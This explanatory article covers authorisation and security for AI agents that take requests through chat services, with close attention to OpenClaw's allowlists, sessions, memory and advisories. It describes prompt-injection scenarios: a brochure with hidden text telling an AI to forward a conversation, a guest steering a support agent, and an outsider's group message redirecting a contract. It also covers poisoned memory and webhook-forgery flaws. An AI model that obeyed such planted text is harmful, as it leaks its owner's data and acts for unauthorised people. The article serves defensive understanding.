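# AI agents in chat channels: authorisation and prompt injection

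## From separate apps to agents in chat

An AI agent is software built on a language model that can both answer questions and use tools to carry out actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, booking a flight or changing a program's code. Until recently, most people used agents through a dedicated app or a programmer's terminal. Since late 2025, more and more agents have instead taken requests through chat channels, which here means any direct or group conversation on a messaging service such as Slack, Microsoft Teams, WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord.

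Moving from separate apps to agents in chat changes who can make a request and the context in which it appears. A message typed among colleagues, or forwarded from a stranger, can now lead an agent to send a file or change an account. The login and permission screens of apps do not carry over automatically, and much of the security work on chat agents involves rebuilding them in channels that were not designed for them.

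### One request, two routes

Suppose Mara, who works at a small design firm, wants to send the latest version of a contract to a client named Leo. She logs in to a file-storage app with a password and perhaps a code from her phone. The app ties everything she does in that session to her account and shows only the folders that account may open. She picks the file, presses the share button, enters Leo's address and chooses whether he can edit the file or only read it. If the firm forbids sharing with outsiders, the app blocks the share. Each button runs one function that a programmer wrote in advance, and text in the contract cannot trigger it.

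In a chat channel, Mara asks the agent to send Leo the latest contract. She logged in to the messaging service, possibly weeks ago, but not to the file store. The agent has to work out from the conversation which Leo she means and which of several drafts counts as the latest. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request to run an action, in this case sending a particular file to a particular address. Six other people share the channel, including an outside contractor, and any of them could have made the same request. That morning, somebody pasted in an email from the client. All of this may end up in the context, which is all the text the model sees when deciding what to do next.

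Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, distinguish agents from traditional applications by what controls their behaviour. Code determines what a traditional application does, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to look for bugs in how it handles input. In an agent, the model's output also controls behaviour, and any text that reaches the context can influence that output. An agent in a dedicated app has this weakness too if it opens email or web pages. In chat, more people can address the agent, and more material from elsewhere appears in the same stream of text.

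### Who is asking, what they may do, and what the agent reads

Authentication means establishing who someone is. A bank's website does this by asking a customer for a password and then a code from their phone. An agent in a chat channel often relies on the messaging service to do it. For example, organisations can add OpenAI's ChatGPT assistant to Slack or Microsoft Teams. According to OpenAI's help page, *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, a person's Slack or Teams account identifies them when they ask the agent to do something. They need to connect a ChatGPT account only if the administrator, who decides what the organisation's shared agent can access, requires it.

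Authorisation is the separate decision about what that person, or an agent acting on a request, may do. A hotel guest's key card opens only one room, even though the front desk knows who the guest is. In chat, the agent has its own permissions, separate from the user's. Mara may be able to open the contract when the agent cannot, and OpenAI warns users that being able to open a document themselves does not mean @ChatGPT can.

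OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software limited access to an account without sharing the password. Someone who wants a scheduling tool to read their Google calendar goes to Google's own sign-in page, sees what access the tool is requesting, and approves it. Google then issues the tool a token, a string of characters that gives access only to the calendar and that the person can cancel later. Slack has automated the OAuth steps for adding agents from platforms such as OpenAI, LangChain and Airtable, so that a team can do it in a few clicks, as Nuñez reported in *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (2026). The person typically sees the consent screen once, but the tool may keep using the token for later requests. OAuth limits what the software can reach, but it doesn't determine whether a given message in a channel is a good enough reason to use that access.

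Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its owner or administrator did not authorise. The owner is the person who set up a personal agent and has authority over it. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the agent. A guest in a customer-support channel might get an agent that should only answer product questions to post internal price notes. In an indirect injection, the text is inside content the agent reads. Mara asks for a summary of a supplier's brochure, which contains a line of white text on a white page telling any AI system that reads it to forward the conversation to an outside address. Mara is logged in and allowed to ask for the summary, so she passes every check, but the agent never checked whoever wrote the harmful instruction.

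Makers of agents do not claim to have solved prompt injection. Peter Steinberger, the creator of the open-source agent OpenClaw, wrote on the OpenClaw blog in January 2026 that it is still "an industry-wide unsolved problem". OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) says that built-in safeguards help against it, but gives no figure for how often they work.

### From slash commands to shared agents

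Chat channels have had bots for years. The older ones worked largely through slash commands. A user typed a slash and a fixed word, as in Slack's /remind command, and the service ran the one function attached to that word. Language models let users phrase requests more freely before the models gained much power to act. The first ChatGPT app for Slack, in 2023, summarised conversations and drafted replies. TechRadar's *Slack is the latest app to get ChatGPT integration* presented it as a way to access the knowledge stored in an organisation's channel archives.

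By OpenAI's DevDay conference in October 2025, teams could give a programming task to Codex, the company's coding agent, by tagging @Codex in a Slack channel or thread, according to tianpan.co's *OpenAI Dev Day 2025*. The agent collected context from the conversation, did the task and posted a link to the result.

OpenClaw brought a similar arrangement to private individuals a few weeks later. It runs on the owner's own computer and takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack or Teams. Many accounts, including that of Suwansathit and colleagues, say it was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot, but the project's own files show that the name came later. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, extracted every title that the project's front page has carried on the code-hosting site GitHub. The project began on 24 November as Warelay, a "WhatsApp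 Relay", and on 3 December became CLAWDIS, a WhatsApp gateway for AI agents. On 19 December, less than four weeks after it began as a message relay, its subtitle changed to "Personal AI Assistant". The name Clawdbot appeared only on 4 January 2026. It was changed to Moltbot on 27 January, after Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, objected to the resemblance, and to OpenClaw on 30 January.

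Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that users had the agent send emails, summarise inboxes, manage calendars and check in for flights from chat apps already on their phones. By late February, Willison thought "claw" was becoming the general word for agents that run on personal hardware, communicate through messaging and can schedule tasks as well as follow direct instructions. Steinberger had by then announced that he was moving to OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation.

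The large AI companies built agents for organisations, where a shared agent has an administrator and many requesters instead of a single owner. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI introduced workspace agents, which a team builds once and then uses together in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's product team, for example, has one that answers employees' questions in Slack channels and can file a ticket when it finds a new problem.

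Anthropic followed on 23 June with Claude Tag, a beta release for business customers. *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026) compared it to a member of staff. *Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an administrator connects Claude to selected channels and tools, and anyone in those channels can then give it a task by writing @Claude. Everyone in a channel shares one Claude, and a second person can pick up where the first left off. Claude also follows the conversation between requests. If the organisation switches on "ambient" behaviour, Claude posts information that it rates as useful and follows up on threads that have gone quiet, without being tagged.

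In July the payments company Block launched an open-source rival to Slack and GitHub in which agents have their own identities and permissions, according to Euronews' *Forget Slack and Teams* (2026). Slack responded to the demand for coding agents with Slack Code on 20 August. When someone tags a coding agent in a conversation, the agent opens a new channel for the project, shows its plan and code changes there as it works, and archives the channel at the end. Slack Code supports Anthropic's Claude Code, Cognition's Devin, GitHub Copilot and an agent from Vercel, and customers need their own access to whichever agent they use.

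Nuñez describes a demonstration in which someone reported a broken feature and Devin investigated, then opened a pull request, a proposed code change that awaits review. While Devin was working, a designer posted a design file in the channel and the agent incorporated it. This is the attraction for a design team, but it also means that one person's file redirected work that someone else had started, which would not ordinarily happen in a terminal session with one user.

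On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Space, where people and AI edit the same documents inside ChatGPT (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*). It also announced that day that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams, where colleagues already talk (Holt, 2026, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) describe an assistant that staff can message directly or mention in a channel, and that uses the company tools an administrator has connected.

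Two details of that launch allow more people to influence what an agent does. Colleagues without a ChatGPT licence can add context and refine the work in the same conversation, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具* (杨, 2026). The report also covers team tasks, a related feature for recurring work, which can start when a new email or Slack message arrives. The sender may not know that an agent will act on the message.

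### The makers' case for chat

The simplest argument for putting agents in chat is that people already use it. OpenAI wants its agents to join conversations "where work already happens", and Anthropic says much of its own daily work takes place in Slack. Chat also lets the owner of a personal agent direct a computer at home from a phone, which Willison counts among the big selling points of OpenClaw.

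A channel also holds the background that the user of a separate app has to paste in. Mara's colleagues have discussed the contract for a fortnight, so she doesn't need to brief an agent that has read the discussion. Anthropic emphasises that Claude accumulates knowledge of its channel and that users no longer have to explain things from scratch. An agent is useful in a channel because it reads other people's messages, but this also exposes it to anything they write or copy in from elsewhere.

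Slack and its parent company Salesforce argue mostly that agents should work where colleagues can see them. Rob Seaman, who runs Slack, says in Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer* that AI creates value only as part of how a team works, not as "something people go do alone in another tab". Slack (2026) made the same case in its August product news for putting people and agents in one place, where everyone has the same context and can step in at the right moment. This visibility benefits security, because a coding agent in a private terminal may leave no trace that colleagues can see, whereas Slack Code leaves a searchable record and Claude Tag gives administrators a log of each task with the requester's name.

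Nuñez asked Slack's executives whether a company where anyone can summon a coding agent would be overwhelmed by poor work, and they replied that working in the open solves the problem. That is plausible for a bad design decision, since a colleague can read the thread and object. Visibility helps less with a tool call that finishes in two seconds. It doesn't help with direct messages to an agent, which most of these products also allow, because no colleague sees them.

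The number of people who direct agents through chat is hard to establish because most published figures measure something else. Steinberger reported more than 100,000 GitHub stars for OpenClaw at the end of January 2026, and Willison counted 196,000 by the middle of February. A star is a bookmark, which shows interest but not that anyone installed the program. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, but that is the company's total audience. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Tag gives no customer count.

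Productivity claims come from the vendors themselves and deserve even more caution. Anthropic states that an internal version of Claude Tag creates 65% of its product team's code. In a company video quoted in TechFinitive's *Introducing Slack’s newest team member*, an Anthropic employee instead says that Claude Tag opens 65% of the product team's change requests. The share of requests can differ from the share of code because one request may alter a single line and another a thousand, and people may rewrite the code before it is merged. Cognition told Nuñez that its count of merged pull requests had risen tenfold in a few months while headcount grew by about 40%. Agents make small changes easy, so this count would rise even if the value of the work did not. OpenAI's announcement includes a customer testimonial estimating that an agent posting sales briefs to Slack replaces five to six hours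 of work per representative each week. The gains may be real, but these figures don't establish their size or measure the agents' mistakes.

### WhatsApp's rules for outside assistants

An agent can work in a chat channel only as long as the messaging service allows it. Slack encourages outside agents, but Meta, which owns WhatsApp and offers its own assistant there, restricts them. On 15 October 2025 it introduced terms that bar companies from the WhatsApp Business Platform, which connects businesses' systems to WhatsApp, if an AI assistant is the main thing they offer. The terms applied to newcomers immediately and to existing providers from 15 January 2026. TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law* explains that businesses may still use AI that is auxiliary to another service, so a shop can keep a bot that answers questions about deliveries. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta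 solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026) names OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft among the companies shut out.

ChatGPT left WhatsApp in mid-January. Law (2026) wrote in *The Fight for the AI Layer* that 50 million users lost access overnight. The number comes from OpenAI, and in Particle.news' *WhatsApp Bans Third‑Party AI Assistants as ChatGPT Support Ends Jan. 15, 2026* it refers to people who had used the service, some of whom may have stopped before January.

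The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants in Europe for a fee, which the Commission considered equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, according to Chan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta announced an appeal and complained of "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that technical pressures justified the exclusion and that the fees had restored meaningful access, according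 to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), in the version of 15 October 2026, allows general-purpose assistants only where the law obliges Meta to accept them, namely in Brazil, Türkiye and the thirty countries of the European Economic Area. Of these markets, Brazil is the only one where Meta still charges AI providers for ordinary replies, which it calls service messages. Meta says the European charges ended on 13 May, almost four weeks before the Commission's order. All businesses on the platform, including AI providers, may send service messages only in response to a user and within a 24-hour window, which limits how far an assistant can act on its own initiative.

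These terms govern the Business Platform, but a personal agent can connect to WhatsApp another way. By 25 November 2025, the day after its first version, Warelay's front page offered a link to WhatsApp by QR code, the method people use to open WhatsApp in a browser. Software connected this way uses the owner's own account. Anyone with the owner's phone number can message that account, and their messages also reach the agent unless something filters them first.

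## How a chat message becomes an action

OpenClaw filters incoming messages before the model acts on them, and runs further checks before a tool accesses a file or an account. Suppose Mara has installed it on her computer and connected it to Telegram and to her WhatsApp account. She messages it on Telegram, "send the signed contract to Dana". Dana is her accountant and uses WhatsApp.

### The parts of OpenClaw

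Suwansathit and colleagues divide the software into seven parts. Channel adapters, one for each messaging service, receive messages and send replies. The gateway runs all the time, passing messages among the other parts and keeping track of conversations. The agent runtime prepares the text for the model and handles the model's tool calls. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, though the owner can host one locally. A memory system keeps notes and past conversations. Skills are instruction files, often written by other people, that the owner adds for particular tasks. The last part, local execution, runs commands on the owner's machine.

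Each component applies its own rules about whom to trust, and none contains all the rules for Mara's request. Suwansathit and colleagues consider this the main structural weakness of OpenClaw, because an attack that combines faults in several components can still work after one fault is fixed.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what the step trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Mara's typed request | The text with her sender ID | Telegram, to attach the right ID |
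| Sender check | The text and sender ID | A message in OpenClaw's own format, or nothing | Everyone the owner has approved |
| Choice of session | The approved message | The message and the conversation it belongs to | The owner's routing settings |
| Context assembly | The request, history, memory and instructions | One long text for the model | Everyone whose words are in that text |
| Model | The context | A tool call | The model, to pick the right file and the right Dana |
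| Policy check | The tool call | Permission or a refusal | The owner's settings |
| Tool | The permitted call | A WhatsApp message to Dana and a result for the model | The tool, which acts through Mara's account |
| Reply | The tool's result | A confirmation on Telegram | The model's description of what happened |

### From Telegram to the model

A sender ID is a fixed identifier that the messaging service assigns to an account. Mara can change her display name but not her sender ID. The Telegram adapter checks whether her ID is on the allowlist, the list of senders whose messages the agent will process. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code by default, and the agent ignores that person until the owner approves the code. The owner can instead have the agent ignore all strangers, let anyone write, or turn off direct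 messages. These checks have failed in practice, but this example assumes that this one works.

The adapter then converts the message into the same format for every service, with fields for the sender, text, attachments and channel details. OpenClaw also transcribes voice notes before the model gets them, as freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* describes.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. Approving a sender therefore grants that authority, although the owner can set narrower limits for particular people in a group. In the project's experience, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

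Next, the gateway chooses a session, the stored conversation that the message continues. Mara's direct messages all join what OpenClaw calls the main session, so the agent can connect this request with something she wrote on WhatsApp that morning. The gateway labels each session with a key, which determines where a message goes but grants no permission. Within a session, the agent works on one run at a time so that tasks don't interfere with each other.

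The runtime now assembles the context, which contains the conversation, OpenClaw's standing instructions, the available tools, a list of skills, and the owner's files on the agent's role, its user and what it should remember. OpenClaw's *System prompt* gives default limits of 20,000 characters for each of these files and 60,000 in total. The model gets only part of a longer file unless it opens the file itself.

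Under the standing instructions, the model should treat an action as authorised if Mara requests it and a tool for it is available. It should not warn her or ask for further permission. OpenClaw leaves refusals to software outside the model: "Risk is enforced at runtime, not in prompt prose." This is reasonable, since an instruction can influence a model but cannot stop a tool from running. But if that software's settings are too loose, the model is not designed to act as a second check.

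### From the model to Dana

Mara's one-sentence request probably takes several tool calls. The model may first request a search of her contract files. The runtime runs the search and adds the result to the context, and the model then requests a WhatsApp message to Dana with one of the files attached. Every tool result enters the context as text, so if the agent opens a document to look for a signature, the words in the document can affect the next call.

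Before a tool runs, OpenClaw applies the owner's policy on which tools the requester may use. The owner can also install a plugin that inspects each call and can block it. If one plugin blocks a call, another cannot reverse the decision, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Commands on the computer can also be restricted by a list of permitted commands and a prompt that asks the owner to approve. On the default settings for a single owner, however, commands run without a prompt, which the project calls a deliberate choice for ease of use. The sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a command can reach, is also off unless the owner switches it on.

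The default settings also allow the message to Dana. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that an agent with access to the message tool can write to other conversations and services, so a request on Telegram can produce a message on WhatsApp. The owner can restrict the agent to the service or the conversation where the request began.

These defaults control which tools the agent may use. They don't check that the file is the signed contract or that the recipient is the right Dana. If Mara has two contacts with that name and the model picks the wrong one, the call is still valid. OpenClaw advises deciding first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and assuming that the model can be manipulated. A model can also make mistakes without being manipulated, and limiting where the agent can act helps in both cases.

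Dana receives the contract from Mara's own number and may well assume that Mara sent it herself. On Telegram, Mara gets a confirmation written by the model, but she doesn't see the tool calls behind it unless she has turned on more detailed output. The gateway's audit log records which tools ran and how each run ended, but not the messages or the details of each call. Mara would have to check the session transcript or WhatsApp itself to find out which file went to which Dana.

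### Giving orders and adding text

In a group chat, more people can send messages that the agent reads. Suppose Mara, Dana and an outside contractor named Tom share a Telegram group with the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, the gateway first checks whether the owner has allowed the group and the sender, and then whether the message mentions the agent. A mention can be the agent's name or, on services such as Slack, Telegram and Discord, a reply to one of its messages. Approval to send the agent direct messages doesn't carry over to groups.

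The mention rule mainly keeps the agent from answering every message. A mention shows that somebody is addressing the agent, but not who they are or what they may ask for, so the rule cannot replace the allowlist. The model may still see messages that do not mention the agent, because OpenClaw stores them and can add them to the context when a later message mentions the agent.

OpenClaw therefore treats permission to trigger the agent separately from context visibility, which determines whose messages the model can read. By default, the allowlist restricts only the trigger. Suppose Tom is not on the allowlist. He writes in the group that Dana has a new phone number, and the agent does nothing. Ten minutes later, Mara tags the agent and asks it to send Dana the contract. The recent history goes into the context with her request, and the model uses the number Tom posted. OpenClaw selects the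 tools based on who made the current request, in this case Mara, regardless of who wrote the rest of the context. Tom had no authority to instruct the agent, but his message determined where the contract went. He may simply have got the number wrong, but an attacker could use the same route for prompt injection.

The owner can restrict background text to messages from people on the allowlist, with an optional exception for a message that the requester explicitly quotes or replies to. This would have kept out Tom's number, but also useful background, such as his remark that the March version is the signed one. The setting covers only background from the messaging service, such as history, threads and quotations. If Mara copies Tom's words into her request, or the agent finds them in a document, they still reach the model.

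OpenClaw does not consider the model's ability to read text from people who are not on the allowlist a vulnerability by itself. A report has to show that somebody got past a permission check or another security boundary. Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 security advisories for OpenClaw from 31 January to 15 April 2026. Of these, 121 concerned connections to the gateway, 119 the handling of incoming messages, and only 11 the context. Under its current rules, the project closes reports of prompt injection alone without action, so the small number of context advisories may reflect what the project accepts as a security fault more than how safe the context is.

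### Shared and separate sessions

The single main session suits an agent that only its owner talks to. It becomes a problem if Mara also lets Dana send the agent direct messages, because Dana's messages join the same conversation and the model answers her with Mara's earlier messages in its context. Dana might ask an innocent question about this year's accounts and get an answer that draws on something Mara wrote about replacing her. OpenClaw's *Session management* warns owners about this and recommends a separate session for each sender. The software's security audit command suggests the same change when it detects several people writing to the agent.

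Chat users probably expect a direct message to stay between them and the recipient. Separate sessions come closer to that, but on default settings, an agent that runs outside a sandbox can list, read and search the transcripts of every session on its gateway. Dana's new session no longer starts with Mara's messages in the context, but the agent could still look them up while working on Dana's request.

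Groups have their own sessions by default, but these are not fully isolated either. According to OpenClaw's *The main session*, the main session receives short notices of group activity, and the agent can then read more with its session tools. This helps when Mara asks what she missed. For people who do not trust one another, OpenClaw recommends separate gateways, ideally under different user accounts or on different computers.

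### Memory and work that outlasts the requester

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the main session approaches that limit, the agent saves lasting facts to a file of daily notes, and OpenClaw then replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. OpenClaw also loads a file of long-term memory, MEMORY.md, into every new session. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of this type as keeping long-term knowledge in specialised databases, but OpenClaw's memory files are ordinary text, so Mara can open and correct them.

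She would need to know that something was wrong. If the agent saves Tom's number as a fact about Dana, it may use the number weeks later in a different conversation. The filter on group history does not apply to memory files. Tom cannot remove the number by deleting his message, because editing or deleting a chat message does not change OpenClaw's earlier transcript. Wang and colleagues point out that harmful text in an agent's memory can keep affecting its decisions long after the original source is gone.

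The work can also continue after the requester has left the conversation. By default, a run can last up to 48 hours. If the owner removes a sender from the allowlist during that time, the change applies to new messages but does not stop the reply to a request the agent has already accepted.

Scheduled tasks last longer still. Mara might ask the agent to send Dana any newly signed contracts every Friday. The gateway, not the model, keeps the schedule, and OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks* explains that it survives a restart. At the set time the gateway starts the agent, which does the work and can post the result in a chat, as OpenClaw's *Automations* describes. OpenClaw records the verified person who started a new automation, but the record does not change which tools the job can use. No message comes in on Friday, so an adapter has no sender to check. If Mara has since changed accountants, Dana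 will keep receiving the contracts until somebody cancels the task.

The agent also wakes for periodic checks called heartbeats, about every 30 minutes by default according to OpenClaw's *Automation and tasks*. A scheduled task can start in a fresh session, but a heartbeat runs with the full context of the main session, including any notices from groups. The agent can therefore notice something that happened in a group even when Mara has asked for nothing.

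### End-to-end encryption

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message so that only the recipients' devices, and not the service carrying it, can unscramble it. Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages this way by default. When the agent sends Dana the contract on WhatsApp, encryption still protects the file from WhatsApp and from anyone who intercepts it on the way.

End-to-end encryption doesn't protect the text from software that reads the messages at either end. The agent needs the plain text to answer Dana's reply. OpenClaw stores a transcript on Mara's computer and passes the context to whichever company runs the model. The connection to that company is normally encrypted, but the company's servers must decrypt the text before the model can process it. Running the model on Mara's computer would avoid this transfer, but the transcript would still be stored there.

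OpenClaw offers incognito sessions, which keep the transcript only in the computer's working memory and delete it after at most 24 hours, though an outside model provider still processes the text. The owner can start one only from OpenClaw's own interface, so ordinary WhatsApp requests are not covered. If the agent runs on OpenAI's Codex software, Codex also writes each submitted message to a log on disk, and OpenClaw cannot turn this off.

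Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argues that agents undermine the purpose of secure messaging. In *Signal’s president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet’s security* (Nolan, 2025), she says that an agent would need access to a person's Signal contacts and messages, and that this access "really nullifies our reason for being". An attacker who controls the agent can read the messages without breaking the encryption. Whittaker objects most strongly to agents built into operating systems, which threaten developers' ability to keep their apps secure. OpenClaw's owner chooses to install it, but it poses much of the same danger once it can run commands freely on the owner's computer.

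Meta's general position partly answers Whittaker, though the company was not responding directly. Nolan reports that Meta says its AI features work only when people choose to use them, and that its assistant cannot read messages unless somebody sends them to it. This is a good answer for small tasks such as translation, in which Nolan finds some consumer interest. Mara can send the assistant one paragraph without giving it access to her other conversations.

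An agent that has to find the contract, identify Dana and write to her from Mara's account needs standing access to that account, which Dana never agreed to. Dana may have chosen an encrypted app to keep her messages away from other companies, but Mara's agent can still pass them on. Mara could instead give the agent its own phone number, so that it received only messages sent to that number or posted in groups it had joined. The agent then couldn't read Dana's private messages to Mara, but it also couldn't continue their existing conversation.

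## Checking who sent the message

An agent with its own phone number can read less of its owner's correspondence, but anyone who learns the number can write to it. OpenClaw therefore uses ordinary code to check each message before the model sees it. The code must verify that the message came from the messaging service, identify the account that sent it, and check whether the owner lets that account use the agent.

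A model is unreliable at answering these questions because a sender can try to persuade it. A sender can't persuade a program that compares an ID with a list, although the program may compare the wrong things. This stage accounts for 119 (25.3%) of the 470 OpenClaw advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues collected. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw and does not mean that anyone exploited it.

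The researchers closely read the 35 channel advisories among the 190 in their February snapshot. Thirteen describe allowlists that let the wrong person in, and ten describe adapters that failed to verify where a message came from. In the other twelve, the adapter leaked credentials or passed on content that could carry an injection. One adapter, for example, wrote a Telegram bot's secret token to a log. The researchers give no such breakdown for the full set of 119.

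### Signatures on incoming messages

An adapter can get messages by repeatedly checking the service for new ones or by receiving webhooks, which are automatic notices that the service sends to a web address on the gateway. An adapter that checks for messages contacts the service itself, so the source of the reply is known. A webhook address has to accept connections from outside, so anyone who finds it can send a notice in the right format with Mara's sender ID filled in. The allowlist will then approve a message that Mara never wrote.

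Cryptographic signatures let the adapter detect forged or altered notices. In HMAC-SHA256, the method Suwansathit and colleagues recommend, the service and the adapter share a secret. The service computes a short code from the secret and the notice's contents, and sends the code with the notice. The adapter repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. If a stranger altered the notice, or wrote it without knowing the secret, the codes will not match and the adapter should discard the notice.

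The ten webhook failures in the February snapshot affected adapters for Slack, Discord, Matrix and the telephone services Twilio and Telnyx, among others. The Telnyx adapter lacked the sender check, and the Telegram adapter skipped it when it should not have. The Twilio adapter exempted requests that came from the gateway's own computer. Many owners run a proxy on that computer, a program that receives outside traffic and forwards it to the gateway, so a request from outside can look local.

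Suwansathit and colleagues found that exceptions of this kind effectively turned verification off in live installations. Twilio's exception was an option described in the documentation as "less secure", though the researchers think the right word was "incorrect". The fixes removed the exceptions, so the adapters verify every notice.

A genuine message can still reach the agent under the wrong account's policy. GitLab's public database of flaws in open-source software lists an example in the Google Chat adapter. If several accounts shared a web address and a message passed verification for more than one of them, the adapter used the first match, even if the message was meant for a different account.

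### Four settings for direct messages

Once the adapter knows which account wrote, the owner's setting for direct messages decides what happens next.

| Setting | Approved sender | Unknown sender |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | The agent processes the message | Gets a code, and the agent ignores the message until the owner approves |
| Allowlist | The agent processes the message | The adapter blocks the message and sends no code |
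| Open | The agent processes the message | The agent processes the message if the allowlist contains "*", which stands for everyone |
| Disabled | The agent ignores the message | The agent ignores the message |

Suppose Dana writes to Mara's agent for the first time under the pairing setting. She gets an eight-character code that expires after an hour, according to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, and her message never reaches the model. Mara can approve the request in OpenClaw's control panel, which shows the sender ID, or by typing the code into a terminal.

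The code helps Mara pick out Dana's request if Dana passes it on in some other way, such as by phone. Unlike a password, it gives Dana no access until Mara approves the request. If Mara approves a request just because it comes with a familiar name, she could let in an impostor.

OpenClaw holds up to three pending requests for each of the agent's accounts on a service and ignores any others until a place becomes free. This protects Mara from a flood of requests, but three strangers can keep Dana waiting for up to an hour unless Mara clears the queue. Dismissing a request does not block the sender, who can ask again.

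Approving a sender can also grant more than Mara intends. OpenClaw recognises a "command owner", an account that may restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. If there is no command owner yet, approving a pairing code in the terminal automatically makes the sender one. Later approvals allow only direct messages. This is convenient if Mara pairs her own phone first, but if she approves her accountant Dana first, Dana gets administrative control of the agent. The control panel offers command ownership as a separate choice.

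The allowlist setting suits an owner who already knows the sender ID of everyone they want to admit. To open the agent to the public, the owner must both choose "open" and add the wildcard "*" to the allowlist. If the owner forgets the wildcard and the list still contains specific IDs, OpenClaw admits only those senders.

BlueBubbles is an optional plugin that connects OpenClaw to Apple's iMessage. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22170*, if the allowlist was empty under the pairing and allowlist settings, the plugin could treat anyone who sent a direct message as authorised, even though the owner had approved nobody.

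A few services have looser defaults. According to OpenClaw's *Security and access control*, OpenClaw accepts every workspace member on the workspace service ClickClack unless the owner changes the setting. Whoever admits people to the workspace therefore decides who can use the agent.

### Group rules

Groups have their own settings, and by default the agent works only in groups the owner has listed. OpenClaw advises owners to decide who may trigger the agent based on who is in the group. It considers it normal for any member to trigger the agent in a private room for a family or trusted team. If strangers can join or post, it recommends either a sender allowlist or requiring messages to mention the agent, though only the allowlist checks who sent the message.

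The BlueBubbles plugin also failed to separate the two kinds of approval. In version 2026.2.25, someone the owner had approved only for direct messages could pass the sender check in a group, according to GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026). If Mara let a client ask the agent about delivery dates in private, he could also give it instructions in her team's group, where the team discusses other clients' business.

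An owner can define a named list of people once and use it in several channels. OpenClaw's *Access groups* describes these lists as "allowlist aliases, not roles", because they do not grant permission to use any tool. Mara has to enter Dana's ID separately for each service, since OpenClaw cannot match a person's Telegram account to their Discord account. If she misspells the name of a list in her settings, that entry admits nobody.

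On Discord, a list can instead be everyone who can currently view a particular channel. OpenClaw looks up the sender on Discord each time and refuses access if it cannot complete the lookup. Using the channel this way saves work for a team that already keeps its membership up to date, but a moderator who lets a contractor into the channel may unknowingly give them access to the agent.

### Why a name cannot serve as an identity

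Nextcloud Talk, the chat service in the Nextcloud collaboration suite, sends webhooks that contain both a permanent user ID and a changeable display name. OpenClaw's adapter first looked for the ID on the allowlist. If it found no match, it looked for the display name.

Suppose an owner allowed the user whose permanent ID was "alice". Even though the owner had entered the ID correctly, any other Nextcloud user could pass the check by choosing "alice" as a display name, because the adapter compared the allowed ID with display names. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected only people who had installed the optional Nextcloud plugin, and version 2026.2.6 fixed it by leaving the display name out of the comparison.

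OpenClaw let owners put either a Telegram username or Telegram's permanent numeric ID on the allowlist. No two accounts can have the same username at the same time, but people can give up a username, and somebody else can then claim it. If Mara had listed Dana's username and Dana later changed it, whoever claimed the old one would have gained Dana's access to the agent, and Mara's settings would have looked the same.

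OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) gives this flaw a severity of 6.9. To exploit it, an attacker had to wait for a listed username to become available, while a Nextcloud user could change a display name immediately. Since version 2026.2.14, the Telegram adapter has accepted only numeric IDs.

In both cases, the developers had meant to accept names. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the automated tests for the Nextcloud adapter confirmed that matching by name worked but did not check whether it was safe. One Telegram test checked that the agent accepted group messages from people listed by username. Since the fix, the same test checks that the agent rejects such messages.

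Owners with old Telegram settings can run a repair command that replaces each username with the numeric ID of the account that currently holds it. This keeps existing users from losing access, but if a username now belongs to someone else, the command puts that person's permanent ID on the allowlist. Owners should confirm old entries with the people concerned.

### One mistake in many adapters

The February snapshot had other allowlist flaws, including in the adapters for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and the workplace service Feishu. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the repetition to the way OpenClaw grew, with developers writing each of the 15 adapters separately and deciding for themselves which field identified a sender. The services' documentation distinguishes permanent IDs from changeable names, but OpenClaw did not force developers to use that information.

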